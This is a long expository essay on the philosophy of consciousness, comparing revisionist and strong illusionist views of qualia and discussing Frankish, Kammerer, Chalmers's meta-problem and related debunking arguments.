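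*Revisionists* about qualia accept NP but don't think NE follows from it, while *strong illusionists* accept both. Chrisley and Sloman compare the two views to illusion and hallucination. When a straight stick half under water looks bent, the viewer sees a real stick but misperceives its shape. Someone with a high fever may see a rat on the bed when nothing is there. Revisionists think introspecting qualia is like seeing the stick, while strong illusionists think it is more like seeing the rat. Chrisley and Sloman therefore suggest that "hallucinationism" would be a more accurate name for strong illusionism.

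The comparison is a little unfair to strong illusionists, who agree that introspection responds to something real in the brain. A better comparison might be someone who wakes in the dark and mistakes a coat on the door for an intruder. She is seeing something real, though it isn't an intruder. Revisionists and strong illusionists can agree about what introspection responds to and still disagree about whether "qualia" was a name for it.

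### What strong illusionists deny

Keith Frankish, the philosopher who named strong illusionism, compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought, in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). If someone appeared to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow for it, explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends looking for the trick for consciousness too. On his view, experiences don't have phenomenal properties, the felt qualities that supposedly make it like something to have an experience. The task is to explain why experiences seem to have these properties.

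In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) denies the existence of *irreducibly subjective* properties, which would exist only for the person who has them and which no description of what a state does could capture. He doesn't deny that people see colours or feel pain. He keeps the word "illusion" because even people who reject irreducibly subjective properties remain inclined to believe in them, much as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

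Frankish calls revisionism *weak illusionism* and argues that it is unstable. He defines a *quasi-phenomenal* property as a physical property that is not a felt quality but that introspection typically misrepresents as one. If experiences have only quasi-phenomenal properties, he thinks saying that felt qualities are real is as misleading as saying that psychokinesis is real because conjurors can create the impression of it. Revisionists therefore need felt qualities that are physical but more than quasi-phenomenal, and Frankish doubts that anything fits this description once privacy, intrinsicness and ineffability are removed. *What is at Stake in Illusionism?* also treats every position between illusionism and the rejection of physicalism as untenable. *Sceptical Alternatives*, however, defends one such position, "modest realism", which holds that experiential states exist but people can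 be mistaken about them.

The challenge is serious for any revisionist who insists that something qualitative is left over, but it matters less to Sloman and Chrisley, who identify qualia with the virtual machine states that a person observes when she attends to how things appear to her. Frankish would probably call the properties of these states quasi-phenomenal. He allows that people could redefine phenomenal properties as whatever causes them to believe in felt qualities, much as scientists came to treat colours as whatever causes colour sensations. He advises against it because the term is so closely tied to dualism. The two sides could therefore agree about every state in a person's head and disagree only about which of them, if any, should be called qualia.

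### Gold before chemistry

Opponents can accuse both views of changing the subject. If "qualia" just means private, intrinsic, indescribable qualities, then Sloman and Chrisley are talking about something else. Frankish faces a similar complaint about the word "consciousness". Galen Strawson accuses Dennett of reversing its ordinary meaning so that he can still say consciousness exists. Frankish replies that Hippocrates denied that the gods sent epileptic seizures without denying that people had them.

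Chrisley and Sloman answer by distinguishing what a word means to its users from what it refers to. Many alchemists thought gold was a compound of sulphur and mercury. Chemists now say it is an element whose atoms have 79 protons. The alchemists were still wrong about gold, rather than right about some other substance, because gold was what they handled, weighed and named. On this *causal theory of reference*, which Chrisley and Sloman take from Saul Kripke, a word can keep referring to the same thing while beliefs about that thing change completely. They propose that "qualia" refers to whatever virtual machine states cause and regulate people's use of the word. In the comments on *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), Peter Carruthers similarly defines qualia as whatever property gives rise to the thought experiments behind the hard problem.

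The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues along the same lines that people learn words for experiences from examples, not descriptions, so the words refer to whatever physical states the examples have in common. In *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish replies that people can learn a word from examples and still build a description into it. In an earlier article, he imagines a credulous guest at a séance who points at something and says "that kind of ectoplasm". The thing is real, perhaps a piece of muslin, but nobody concludes that ectoplasm exists and is made of cotton. Whether the revisionists or Frankish is right depends on whether "qualia" works like "gold", which refers to whatever its examples have in common, or like "ectoplasm", which has a description built into it.

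### Phlogiston, witches and robots

The causal theory could easily imply that too many things exist. Something caused people to talk about witches, mermaids and phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. If a word refers to whatever causes its use, all of these exist, though they are not quite what people expected. Chrisley and Sloman accept that this would make revisionism trivial, but reply that the causes of a word's use must be *sufficiently unified* to count as one thing. The causes of talk about mermaids presumably included manatees, hoaxes and other sailors' stories, which have little in common. Whether the causes of talk about qualia are more unified is, they say, an empirical question.

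Phlogiston is an awkward example for this reply. Chemists used it to explain burning and rusting, which both turned out to involve combination with oxygen. The causes were fairly unified, yet hardly anyone says that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen, probably because chemists expected burning things to release phlogiston, whereas they take up oxygen. So a word refers to the cause of its use only if that cause also does enough of what people thought the thing did.

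Perceptual states that a person can observe in herself do quite well on this second test. They differ when she looks at red and at green, they change as she walks round a table, and they lead her to say how things look. But they are not intrinsic, or private in principle. How many of the expected properties a state can lack and still be called a quale depends partly on how we decide to use the word, so the question is less purely empirical than Chrisley and Sloman suggest.

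Qualia can pass the test of unity even if different mechanisms explain why they seem simple, private and indescribable. Gold's colour and weight also have different explanations, yet both are properties of gold. Unity depends on whether the different appearances are appearances of the same states. If they are not, Chrisley and Sloman point out, an opponent of qualia must explain why there seemed to be something private, something intrinsic and so on, and also why all these seemed to be one thing.

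Chrisley and Sloman's main claim is that certain virtual machine states would be suitable referents for the word "qualia". Whether humans have such states depends on how they are built, so Chrisley and Sloman do not claim to know that humans have qualia. They offer it as a hypothesis that humans and some animals have these states, and if it proved false, they would be inclined to give up qualia altogether. They also note that engineers might build robots that did have suitably unified states, in which case robots would have qualia and humans would not. Some of these robots might mistakenly insist that their human forerunners had qualia and that they themselves did not, because they were not biological.

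This possibility fits poorly with the causal theory. If nothing suitable caused human talk about qualia, the human word refers to nothing, and building a robot later cannot give it a referent. Similarly, if biologists bred a creature that was half woman and half fish, sailors' old stories would still not have been about it. The robots' word "qualia" might refer to the robots' own states. But to say that robots have what humans only thought they had, Chrisley and Sloman must identify qualia by what they do rather than by what caused the human word.

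### Carruthers's list

Revisionists and strong illusionists both have to explain why experience seems other than it is. Chrisley and Sloman use Carruthers's list of five questions, mentioned at the start: how conscious states come to have a feel, and why they seem intrinsic, indescribable, private and infallibly known. A revisionist can accept the list as it stands. A strong illusionist must reword the first question, because on that view there is only the impression of a feel, and the other four, because they mention properties that a strong illusionist doesn't believe in. Chrisley and Sloman suggest turning all five into questions about speech, such as why people *say* that their experiences have a feel, or that nobody else could know them. Dennett recommends this approach, which he calls *heterophenomenology*. It treats people's reports about their experience as data to explain, without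 assuming that they are true.

In *Explaining the phenomena*, Carruthers uses chick sexing to explain why experience seems intrinsic. People can learn to sort very young chicks by sex just by handling them, without knowing which cues they use. Suppose that Mary has learned to sort chicks into As and Bs, and has no idea that the As are male. She can imagine a world physically identical to ours in which the As are Bs and the Bs are As. She would be wrong to infer that being an A is not a physical property, because she has only discovered that her *concept* of an A includes nothing about the chick's body. Similarly, someone who recognises the look of red without knowing how she does it can imagine that look changing while everything physical stays the same. Carruthers admits that the cases differ in one way, since Mary probably believes that the chicks affect her hands, whereas many people have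 no beliefs about how introspection works. This makes the mistake easier to make about experience.

Explaining the feel itself is much harder. Carruthers proposes that a perceptual state acquires a feel when it is available to a part of the mind that understands the difference between how things are and how they seem. The state then represents both that the tomato is red and that it seems red, and Carruthers identifies the feel with the second of these. Frankish objects that such proposals are plausible only because a creature with these states would be inclined to *judge* that its experiences had a feel. If Frankish is right, Carruthers and the strong illusionist have explained the same thing and only describe it differently.

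Carruthers also shows how much the answer to "Do qualia exist?" depends on how "qualia" is defined. He thinks their existence is beyond dispute if the word means whatever properties make a state feel like something, but he denies that there are any if it means intrinsic properties that do not represent anything.

### When seeming is being

A straight stick can look bent because its appearance is distinct from its shape. Many philosophers deny that we can be mistaken about experience in this way. John Searle argues that if it seems to someone exactly as if she is having conscious experiences, then she is having them. A related objection is that only a conscious subject can have an illusion, so consciousness cannot itself be an illusion.

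Katalin Balog makes the objection more precise in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023). She argues that when someone attends to her excitement and thinks about *this feeling*, the excitement is part of the thought, so the thought cannot occur without it. Similarly, a person who reflects on her thought that new intelligent species might evolve cannot discover that she had no such thought, or that it was really about maple syrup. Balog concludes that comparisons with ghosts and phlogiston fail. A moving curtain can produce the appearance of a ghost when there is no ghost, but if a concept refers to the appearance itself, the appearance cannot occur without the thing the concept refers to.

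Revisionists can accept nearly all of this. Balog does, since she believes that experiences are real and physical, and she does not object to weak illusionism. A person may know for certain that she is excited without being able to tell that her excitement is a state of her brain. A critic might answer that if an experience is however it seems, one that seems simple must be simple. To avoid this conclusion, a revisionist has to separate how an experience feels from what its subject concludes about it. When a person puts a gloved hand in cold water, for example, the wetness she feels need not also feel as if it had no ingredients. She may just conclude that it has none because she notices none.

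Strong illusionists need a different reply, because they deny the feeling itself. Frankish distinguishes two senses of "seems". Illusionists mean that a person *represents* herself as having a greenish experience, and this representation can be false and need not be greenish itself. In the other sense, seeming to have a greenish experience means having another experience with the same greenish feel, so nobody could seem to have the feel without having it. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) describes being under the illusion of qualia as reacting the way someone directly acquainted with qualia would, which includes firmly believing that one is acquainted with them. He also doubts that including an experience in a thought would make the thought about that experience, since a representation containing iron filings would not represent iron just because it contained them.

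Balog thinks that the claim "I am aware of this feeling, but it does not exist" refutes itself in the first person, though she grants that it sounds coherent when translated into the language of brain function. She compares the translation to "Water is not H₂O", which also sounds coherent but is false because it expresses the same proposition as "Water is not water". Her argument works only if the first-person thought contains a feeling, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that.

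Frankish still has to explain why people treat sincere reports of how things seem as final. He imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting "The fire alarm is going off!" The recorded statement cannot be false, because playing it *is* the alarm going off. Similarly, part of having something seem yellow is being disposed to say that it does. This explains the report's authority without any inner yellow, but it guarantees very little, since the alarm may well go off when there is no fire.

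He also argues that people are less reliable about their experience than Balog's view suggests. In experiments on *change blindness*, viewers often miss a large change in a picture if the screen flickers as it happens. Suppose a car in the picture turns from red to green and the viewer doesn't notice. If her colour qualia changed with it, she can be wrong about them. If they stayed red until she noticed, they seem to depend on her judgement, although believers in qualia usually think that people notice colours because of their qualia. Balog answers that doubts about introspection don't extend to an experience that someone is attending to at the time. That seems right about the car, which the viewer presumably wasn't attending to, but it also limits the certainty to a small part of what people suppose they experience.

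The harder problem for Frankish is explaining how anyone could represent a greenish feel if nothing has ever had one. People built the idea of a unicorn from horses and horns, but Balog argues that the concept of a particular feel is too simple to have been built that way. Frankish suspects that such concepts have hidden parts. People with *pain asymbolia* recognise their pains but do not find them unpleasant, so the ordinary concept of pain may combine recognition with distress. He suggests that such a concept gets its content from its role in the mind, including its links with perception, emotion and other concepts. He accepts that this is only a sketch, and that explaining the apparent richness of experience this way will not be easy.

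## Is missing information enough to produce the appearance?

According to premise 4, experience seems to be something it is not because people assume that whatever introspection leaves out is absent. Kammerer (2019), in *How rich is the illusion of consciousness?*, argues that this cannot be the whole explanation. People usually stop making such mistakes once they learn what they have missed, yet many people who know a good deal about the brain still find it hard to believe that experience is nothing more than brain activity.

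### Lies of omission and lies of commission

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in reversed arrowheads. They still look unequal to someone who has measured them. If she had merely believed, without looking, that the lines were unequal, measuring them would have corrected her belief. Psychologists call a mental process *cognitively impenetrable* if a person's knowledge and beliefs do not affect it. Kammerer thinks some impenetrability distinguishes an illusion from an ordinary false belief.

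In a *rich illusion*, an impenetrable process produces a false representation. The Müller-Lyer illusion is rich because the visual system itself represents one line as longer. In a *sparse illusion*, the impenetrable process produces a representation that is accurate but incomplete, and the person draws a false conclusion because of what is missing. The headless woman is a sparse illusion. Someone who has seen the trick often enough can stop concluding that she has no head. Kammerer compares rich illusions to lies of commission and sparse ones to lies of omission.

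Premise 4 describes a sparse illusion. Kammerer directs his argument at other strong illusionists, but it matters just as much to revisionists like Chrisley and Sloman, who think qualia are real and use missing information to explain false beliefs about them.

### Icons, white light and invented qualities

Dennett calls consciousness a *user illusion*, like the one a computer creates with its icons. Someone can drag a document into a folder without knowing how the computer stores it. There is no folder inside the computer, and the document may be stored in pieces across the disk. Dennett thinks introspection gives people a similarly simplified picture of their brain states, and that they mistakenly suppose the states are as simple as the picture. He compares this to thinking that cuteness is a basic property of babies, when it is really their power to make adults want to cuddle them. Kammerer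 classes Dennett's theory as sparse because people can give up this idea about cuteness after some thought.

In *Illusionism Big and Small* (Graziano 2024), the neuroscientist Michael Graziano suggests more specifically that the simplified picture represents attention. Representations in the brain compete with one another, and attention strengthens some of them so that they have more effect on everything else. Graziano suggests that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, the *attention schema*. This model omits neurons and synapses, just as the brain's model of the arm includes its position and rough shape but not its bones or blood vessels. On this view, when someone says that she has an experience of an apple, she is relying on the attention schema.

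As Kammerer reports, Graziano compares the mistake people make about awareness with an old mistake about white light. White light is a mixture of all the colours of the spectrum, but vision does not represent the mixture, so people naturally think of white as pure. Graziano believes this is why most people at first rejected Newton's theory of colour.

Kammerer classifies the attention schema as sparse too, and says that Graziano confirmed this reading in conversation. But Graziano's 2024 article describes the model as depicting "an amorphous, mental essence" and adds that people cannot help thinking of themselves in this way, which makes the classification less certain. A model that depicted an arm as ghostly stuff would be false, not just incomplete like one that left out the bones. Graziano prefers to call consciousness a "caricature" rather than an illusion, and caricatures leave things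 out and distort what remains. Chalmers complains that Graziano hardly explains why a model of attention should make awareness seem ethereal or non-physical.

The clearest example of a rich theory is the philosopher Derk Pereboom's *qualitative inaccuracy hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, introspection represents experiences as having a qualitative nature they lack, much as vision represents the Müller-Lyer lines as having different lengths, and learning about the brain does not change how introspection represents experiences. Pereboom treats the hypothesis as an open possibility and does not speculate about which features of the brain would cause the error.

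### Kammerer's argument

Kammerer argues against sparse theories as follows:

1. If the illusion is sparse, people who learn that introspection is incomplete should be no more reluctant to accept that experience is physical than they are to accept the truth about white light, icons or cuteness.
2. They are much more reluctant.
3. So the illusion is not sparse.

Kammerer mentions his own case in support of premise 2. He is a convinced physicalist, but when he concentrates on his experience, he finds it incredibly hard to think that what he is attending to is physical. He has no such trouble with the icons on his desktop.

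He also cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, in which 56 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind and 27.1 per cent towards the opposite view. Of those surveyed, 23.3 per cent considered zombies, physical duplicates of human beings with no experience, possible, and another 35.6 per cent considered them conceivable but not possible. Nearly 59 per cent could therefore conceive of zombies, and only 16 per cent said they could not. By contrast, almost no educated adult denies that white light is a mixture.

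Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey with 1,785 philosophers in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.93 per cent of those who answered the question about the mind favoured physicalism and 32.08 per cent favoured non-physicalism. The later survey covered a broader population, so comparing its results with the earlier ones does not show that philosophers changed their minds.

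The surveys show that many philosophers reject physicalism, but not why. Some may have been persuaded by an argument, such as Jackson's about Mary, rather than by how experience appears to them. The answers about zombies are also hard to interpret. Someone who knows no chemistry can conceive of water without hydrogen, even though water does not appear to her to lack hydrogen. Kammerer calls the zombie figures a rough, indirect measure. Reports like his own are better evidence because they come from people who accept physicalism but still feel drawn to the opposite view. But when Chalmers reviewed the psychological research in 2018, he found surprisingly little on how widely people share such intuitions.

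If the reluctance is real, a rich theory explains it well. Someone who discovers a lie of omission can keep believing what she was told and add the missing part, but she can't do this with a lie of commission, because the two accounts cannot both be true. Likewise, if introspection represents the look of red as having a quality that no brain state has, then learning that the look of red is a brain state will contradict introspection, and learning more will not remove the contradiction.

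Kammerer's argument is about whether experience seems physical. It is much weaker against premise 4 as an explanation of why experience seems *simple*, because people do not strongly resist being told that a feeling of wetness consists of cold and pressure, or that a violin note contains overtones. A sparse illusion could therefore explain why these experiences seem to have no parts, even if something else is needed to explain why they seem to be more than brain activity.

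### What a rich illusion would cost

Kammerer grants that rich theories have two difficulties that sparse theories mostly avoid. One is explaining how the illusion evolved. Summarising its own activity would help a brain with limited resources, and a habit of treating summaries as complete might be useful in general. It is harder to see why a brain would evolve mechanisms that systematically misrepresent its own states. The Müller-Lyer illusion is a poor precedent because lines do have lengths, which vision normally represents fairly well, whereas strong illusionists hold that nothing has ever had the qualities that introspection attributes to experience.

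The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that the illusion made our ancestors feel their lives had special value, and so gave them a stronger drive to survive. Kammerer replies that evolution could have produced the same result more simply, by giving them a stronger desire to survive.

Rich theories also have to explain how anyone could represent a quality that nothing has ever had, a difficulty Balog raised for Frankish. Frankish answered by appealing to the role that a concept plays in the mind. That answer suits beliefs better than introspective representations, which many philosophers expect to get their content from causal contact with what they represent. The difficulty is smaller for sparse theories, because they place the false content only in the beliefs people form about their experience.

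The argument about qualia could still work if premise 4 were replaced by the claim that introspection creates a rich illusion, representing complex states as simple. People would then judge their experience to be simple whether or not it was, so their judgement would still be weak evidence that it was simple. But Sloman and Chrisley's design would need something added, because links that only leave information out would not give the monitoring layer false information.

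### No second route

A defender of sparse theories can reply that Kammerer's comparisons are unfair, because people have other ways to find out about white light and icons. Newton split white light with a prism and recombined the colours. A programmer can examine how a disk stores a file. The brain's model of the arm is sketchy, but nobody concludes from it that arms have no bones, because people can feel their bones and see them on an X-ray.

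Introspection seems to have no second route of this kind. A woman who doubts that a tomato is red can take it to the window and look again, but if she doubts that it *seemed* red a moment ago, looking again will only tell her how it seems now. A brain scan might in theory reveal that she had misclassified her own state, but she would not recognise the look of red in the pattern of neural activity. The fairest comparison may therefore be with people who heard Newton's theory before they had seen what a prism does, and who were also reluctant to accept it.

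This reply helps, but it does not remove the difference. Most people who accept that icons are simplifications have never examined a disk, but take an expert's word for it without lasting reluctance. Being unable to check something should also leave people unsure about it, yet they feel certain that their experience has a felt quality.

Kammerer considers whether a sparse theory could explain the reluctance by adding another factor, such as an inherited religious belief that the mind is immaterial. He replies that if people can revise this belief when they learn more, it does not explain why their reluctance lasts, and if they cannot, the illusion is at least partly rich. This dilemma largely does not apply to the lack of a second route, because that lack is not a belief, but it still does not explain the certainty.

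### Certainty without a check

Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to derive the certainty from the lack of a check. The theory has three assumptions:

- *Introspective opacity*: a process in the brain classifies a person's sensory states, and she has access to its results but not to how it works.
- *The infallibility intuition*: she feels that she cannot be wrong about how things seem to her. Shabasson suggests that this is because she has neither the means to check such judgements nor any inclination to do so.
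- *The justification constraint*: if she judges that something is so, she also believes, at least tacitly, that she has a reason. It would be absurd to say, "It is raining, but I have no reason to believe that it is."

Suppose the woman looks at a tomato and judges that she is having a red experience. She regards this judgement as certain, so she assumes that something justifies it. Her brain based the judgement on a pattern of neural activity that she cannot access. She therefore unconsciously infers that her experience has a property, felt redness, that justifies the judgement.

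When she looks at grass, she infers a different property by the same steps, because a property that supported both judgements equally would give her no reason to call the experience green rather than red. The two properties do not seem to have parts, so she could not tell them apart by comparing one part of each. She concludes that she must have grasped each of them whole, and takes herself to be directly acquainted with both. On Shabasson's view, neither property exists, so a person who contemplates the redness of her experience is contemplating nothing. Introspection does not even represent what the properties are like, so the theory does not need to explain how it could represent a quality that nothing has.

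Shabasson uses the theory to explain why illusionism strikes people as incoherent and not just false. Most people can imagine living in a simulation, as in *The Matrix*, but reject the idea because they think it wildly unlikely. Denying that experience has a felt quality, however, contradicts something they have deduced from premises they regard as certain.

Shabasson also argues that people do not represent experience as non-physical. Suppose a dualist identified the felt quality of red with some non-physical property, R. We could still imagine R occurring with the felt quality of green, or with no felt quality at all. If so, people resist every proposed explanation of experience, and resistance to physical explanations is only the most familiar case. This is a good objection to the view that the appearance consists only in seeming non-physical.

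The weak point in the theory is the inference to a new property. On Shabasson's own account, the sensory state that the woman's brain has classified does justify her judgement. She is right that something justifies it, and a revisionist could say that this state is what she calls the redness of her experience. She goes wrong only if she adds that the state has no parts or cannot be neural. Shabasson explains the belief that it has no parts by saying that she does not represent any, which restates premise 4. The theory therefore explains people's certainty that something is there better than it explains why that thing seems unlike anything in a brain.

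Kammerer classed an early draft of Shabasson's theory as sparse, but Shabasson regards the final version as rich, because knowledge cannot stop the unconscious inference it posits. If such an inference exists, missing information could lead to a lasting illusion. Premise 4 would then describe an automatic process rather than a careless habit. Shabasson accepts that the theory's explanation of the infallibility intuition is speculative.

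### Chalmers's candidates

Chalmers surveys more than a dozen explanations of why people find consciousness puzzling. He gives hidden mechanisms a central place but thinks they are too weak an explanation on their own, because people often fail to perceive that something is physical, yet it doesn't seem non-physical to them. He therefore looks for mechanisms that could explain more.

One is the attribution of *primitive qualities*, which Chalmers introduces through colour. A visual system needs to track which objects look alike, but it has no access to the physical properties of their surfaces. It can do this efficiently by placing each object on a few scales, such as red to green and light to dark, and representing objects at the same point on these scales as sharing a quality. These scales are separate from the ones for shape and position, so the qualities seem irreducible. The system works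 whether or not any object has such qualities. Introspection might track mental states in the same way. This would give Pereboom's hypothesis a plausible evolutionary history, since the false representation would be a useful shorthand.

People accept fairly easily that tomatoes lack the simple redness they seem to have, but find it much harder to accept the same about their own experiences. Chalmers calls this the *resistance problem* and credits Kammerer with raising it. Many philosophers follow Harman in thinking that the only redness a person notices when looking at a tomato is the tomato's. If they are right, it is unclear what further qualities introspection would need to wrongly attribute to experience.

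Introspection might instead attribute a *primitive relation*. When a robot sees a red square, a long chain of causes connects the square with the robot's internal states. For most purposes, the robot's model of itself can omit the chain and record only that the robot is aware of the square. Awareness will then seem to the robot like a simple, direct link. This resembles Graziano's theory that awareness is a model of attention, but Chalmers doubts that it models attention in particular. He notes that people find the idea of unconscious perception odd at first, which suggests that the model covers everything they perceive, whether or not they attend to it.

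Neither mechanism explains the sense of *acquaintance*, the feeling that experience is directly present to us. An important part of this sense is the idea of *revelation*, which Liu (2020), in *Explaining the Intuition of Revelation*, defines as the thesis that experience reveals the essences of felt qualities. This idea could supply what premise 4 lacks. Someone who thinks that having an experience reveals its whole nature will expect to find neurons in it if it is made of them. When she finds none, she will conclude that it isn't made of neurons, just as she would conclude from an empty fridge that there was no milk. She would have no such expectation about a computer or about a woman standing behind a tall stranger.

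We then need to explain why people believe in revelation. Liu first sketches the explanation that they believe it because it is true. Physicalists have to reject this explanation, since introspection does not reveal anything physical. Liu then turns to an alternative based on Pereboom's hypothesis. Joseph Levine, who described the explanatory gap, argues in *On the Meta-Problem* (2019) that acquaintance is the key to both consciousness and our puzzlement about it, but that serious mysteries remain. Chalmers hopes that some combination of these mechanisms is right, and accepts that his account is incomplete.

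### Why beliefs puzzle us less

The objection about beliefs that Chalmers raised against Armstrong also applies to immediate knowledge. A woman who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia can say so without consulting any evidence about herself. If hidden mechanisms and immediate knowledge were enough to make a state baffling, beliefs would baffle people as much as colours do.

In a reply to Chalmers, Kammerer extends this objection to most of the other candidates. He can represent a white object as touching a red one, which involves simple qualities and a simple relation, and he knows immediately that his name is François. In both cases he can easily suppose that things are not as they appear to him. So a feature can be primitive or immediately known without resisting correction.

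Shabasson's theory has a similar problem. The woman feels she can hardly be wrong about believing Canberra is the capital, she cannot observe the process that leads her to say so, and she assumes she is justified. By the same reasoning, she should infer that believing has its own simple felt quality. Some philosophers report a non-sensory experience of thinking, but as Chalmers observes, such reports are less common and less striking than reports of sensory experience.

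Chalmers suggests that people may find it easier to represent what beliefs do. The woman knows that her belief would lead her to look for the Australian parliament in Canberra rather than Sydney. But people know just as well that pain makes them pull away, cry out and avoid whatever hurt them, and pain puzzles them far more than belief does.

Another of his suggestions explains pain better. People identify a belief by its content, which they can put into a sentence, but they seem to identify a pain or a colour by a quality. If introspection gives them no further information, they can still state the belief, but they have nothing to describe about the pain or colour beyond that quality. This explains why hidden mechanisms matter more for sensations than for beliefs, but it assumes that sensations seem to have qualities, which missing information alone does not explain.

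Not every sensory state is puzzling. Few people find it mysterious that a ringing phone sounds as if it comes from a particular direction, and they can also see the phone or reach for it. Perhaps people assume that what is hidden is absent mainly when they can identify a quality in only one way. If so, a sensory quality should seem less mysterious the more senses people can use to identify it. Psychologists could test this by asking people to compare how mysterious they find shapes, textures, sounds, colours and smells.

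## Does this explain experience or only what we say about it?

Suppose scientists could explain everything anyone has said about how red looks. Some philosophers would think that nothing remained to be explained. Others would reply that the scientists had explained the words but not how red looks. The last step of the argument about qualia concerns only the words and the judgements behind them. It holds that when people judge their experience to be simple or private, their judgement is weak evidence that it is. Whether that step works, and how much it shows, depends on how our reasons for holding a belief change when someone explains it without assuming that it is true.

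### The meta-problem

Chalmers's *meta-problem of consciousness* is to explain why people say things like "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical", or are disposed to say them. It differs from the hard problem, which is to explain why activity in the brain comes with experience. Chalmers counts the meta-problem among the easy problems because speaking is a kind of behaviour.

The explanation has to be *topic-neutral*, meaning it cannot mention consciousness, feelings or anything similar. "She says that red is indescribable because it is indescribable" would not count, but an account of which signals reach the processes that produce speech would. This rule lets people who disagree about whether experience exists work on the same problem. Leaving experience out of the explanation does not assume that it has no effects. A psychologist can likewise describe the steps by which someone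 adds two numbers without mentioning the neurons that carry them out.

Chalmers sorts the intuitions that need explaining into four main kinds:

- Consciousness is hard to explain.
- It is non-physical, or somehow fundamental.
- People know their own experience in a special way, and cannot easily know anyone else's.
- A physical duplicate of a person could lack experience, or have different experiences.

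Limited access best explains the intuitions about knowledge. Chalmers adds the candidate mechanisms described earlier, such as the attribution of simple qualities, mainly to explain the others. He also thinks a good solution should explain why some people don't have these intuitions. Psychologists have done little work on how common the intuitions are, but Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo found that people think a mental phenomenon will be harder for science to explain if it involves subjective experience or if only the person who has it can access it.

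### The debunking argument

Some critics of religion argue that people would believe in gods whether or not there were any, so the fact that they do believe is no reason to think that gods exist. Chalmers sets out a similar *debunking argument* about consciousness:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. Beliefs with an explanation of that kind are not justified.
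3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

This argument targets the belief that experience exists. The last step of the argument about qualia targets only beliefs about what experience is like, and someone can accept that step without accepting this argument. Similarly, the bent look of a stick in water is poor evidence about its shape but good evidence that there is a stick.

An explanation of a belief can also seem "independent" of what the belief is about merely because it doesn't mention it. A physicist could explain a woman's belief that there is a table in front of her by describing particles, light and neurons, without using the word "table". This would not undermine her belief, because some of those particles make up the table. An explanation that does not mention something undermines belief in it only if the thing also played no part in the events described. On Sloman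 and Chrisley's account, qualia did play a part in those events, even if the explanation mentions only neurons.

A topic-neutral explanation of our judgements about experience is harder to reconcile with the view that experience is not physical. Chalmers offers several replies for people who hold that view, including that acquaintance with an experience justifies beliefs about it, whatever caused them. He prefers the reply that experience might *realise* the processes that produce our judgements. Science describes what those processes do, but perhaps not what carries them out, just as a description of a calculation doesn't specify whether a brain or a chip performs it. If experience carries them out, then it causes people's talk about experience, even though a topic-neutral explanation never mentions it. Chalmers admits that nobody has shown how experience could play exactly the part required.

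The alternative is that experience merely accompanies the right brain processes because of some law of nature. Those processes would make people say they were conscious even without that law, so it would be a remarkable coincidence that they are right. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called it a miracle in 2008. Chalmers thinks that realisation, in which experience carries out the processes itself, reduces the coincidence without quite removing it. If something else could have carried out the same processes, people are lucky that experience does. But this may be no worse than the luck of seeing a table, since something else could have caused the same belief.

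Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism were true, nobody would. An illusionist will reply that her theory predicts that people will find it obvious that they do. Chalmers agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds this obvious. He concedes that an onlooker might find the illusionist's side of the exchange more interesting.

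However strong this reply is, it covers only the obvious claim that a burn hurts. The further claims that the hurting has no parts, or that it is not a process in the brain, are not obvious in the same way. A person could therefore resist the debunking argument about pain and still accept that limited access undermines most of what philosophers have added to the claim that a burn hurts.

### Three explanations of one sentence

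Chalmers hopes that solving the meta-problem would help us understand the hard problem. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that it probably would not, because each of the main positions on the hard problem already has a way to explain what people say, such as when a woman with toothache says, "This feeling can't just be something in my brain."

- A *dualist* can say that introspective processes led her to say it, and that a non-physical feeling accompanies those processes or helps to carry them out.
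- A *reductive realist* can say that the feeling is one of her brain states, which introspection presents as something else.
- An *eliminativist* can say that introspection represents a feeling and that there isn't one.

All three could agree on a complete wiring diagram of her brain, but White argues that we would have to take a side on the hard problem before we could tell which of them has correctly explained her words. The difficulty would be worse with extraterrestrials or future AI systems, whose insides might be very unlike ours.

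White's point supports the last step of the argument about qualia. If conflicting theories of experience all lead us to expect the same sentence, hearing it gives us no reason to prefer one of them. The same point also limits the argument, which cannot show that experience *is* physical. To show that, White's reductive realist has to rely on older considerations, such as dualists' difficulty in explaining how experience affects behaviour.

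White and Chalmers also disagree about positions like Chrisley and Sloman's, on which experience exists but lacks some of the features people ascribe to it. Chalmers objects that removing these features makes the hard problem no easier. Someone can be undecided about whether experience is intrinsic, simple or indescribable and still wonder why there is anything it is like to be her. White replies that such a position could give the right account of people's words even if it left that question open. White adds that if experience is physical, there must be a physical explanation of why some brain states have the features of experience and others do not, although people may be unable to understand it. This reply doesn't supply the explanation, but it does show that a revisionist can be right about experience without being able to make it intelligible.

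### Dualists from the start

David Papineau thinks the puzzle has a different source, the assumption that the brain and experience are two things that need connecting. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he says people already make this assumption when they state the hard problem in the usual way, by asking how the brain "gives rise to" consciousness. Fire gives rise to smoke, which is a different thing from fire. But H₂O does not give rise to water, and the books on Papineau's shelves do not give rise to his library, because in each case they are the same thing.

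Philosophers have more often traced the puzzle to a failure of deduction. They say someone could work out from a full physical description of a lake that it contains water, but nobody could work out from a full physical description of a brain how red looks to its owner. Papineau replies that many other facts also seem to resist deduction from physics, yet they don't perplex anybody in this way. Specialists disagree about whether experience is a special case, so it is hard to believe that such a fine point is what puzzles people who have never thought about deduction. Papineau thinks people are puzzled because nearly everyone starts out with an intuition that mind and brain are distinct. Joseph Levine had come round to a similar view by 2004.

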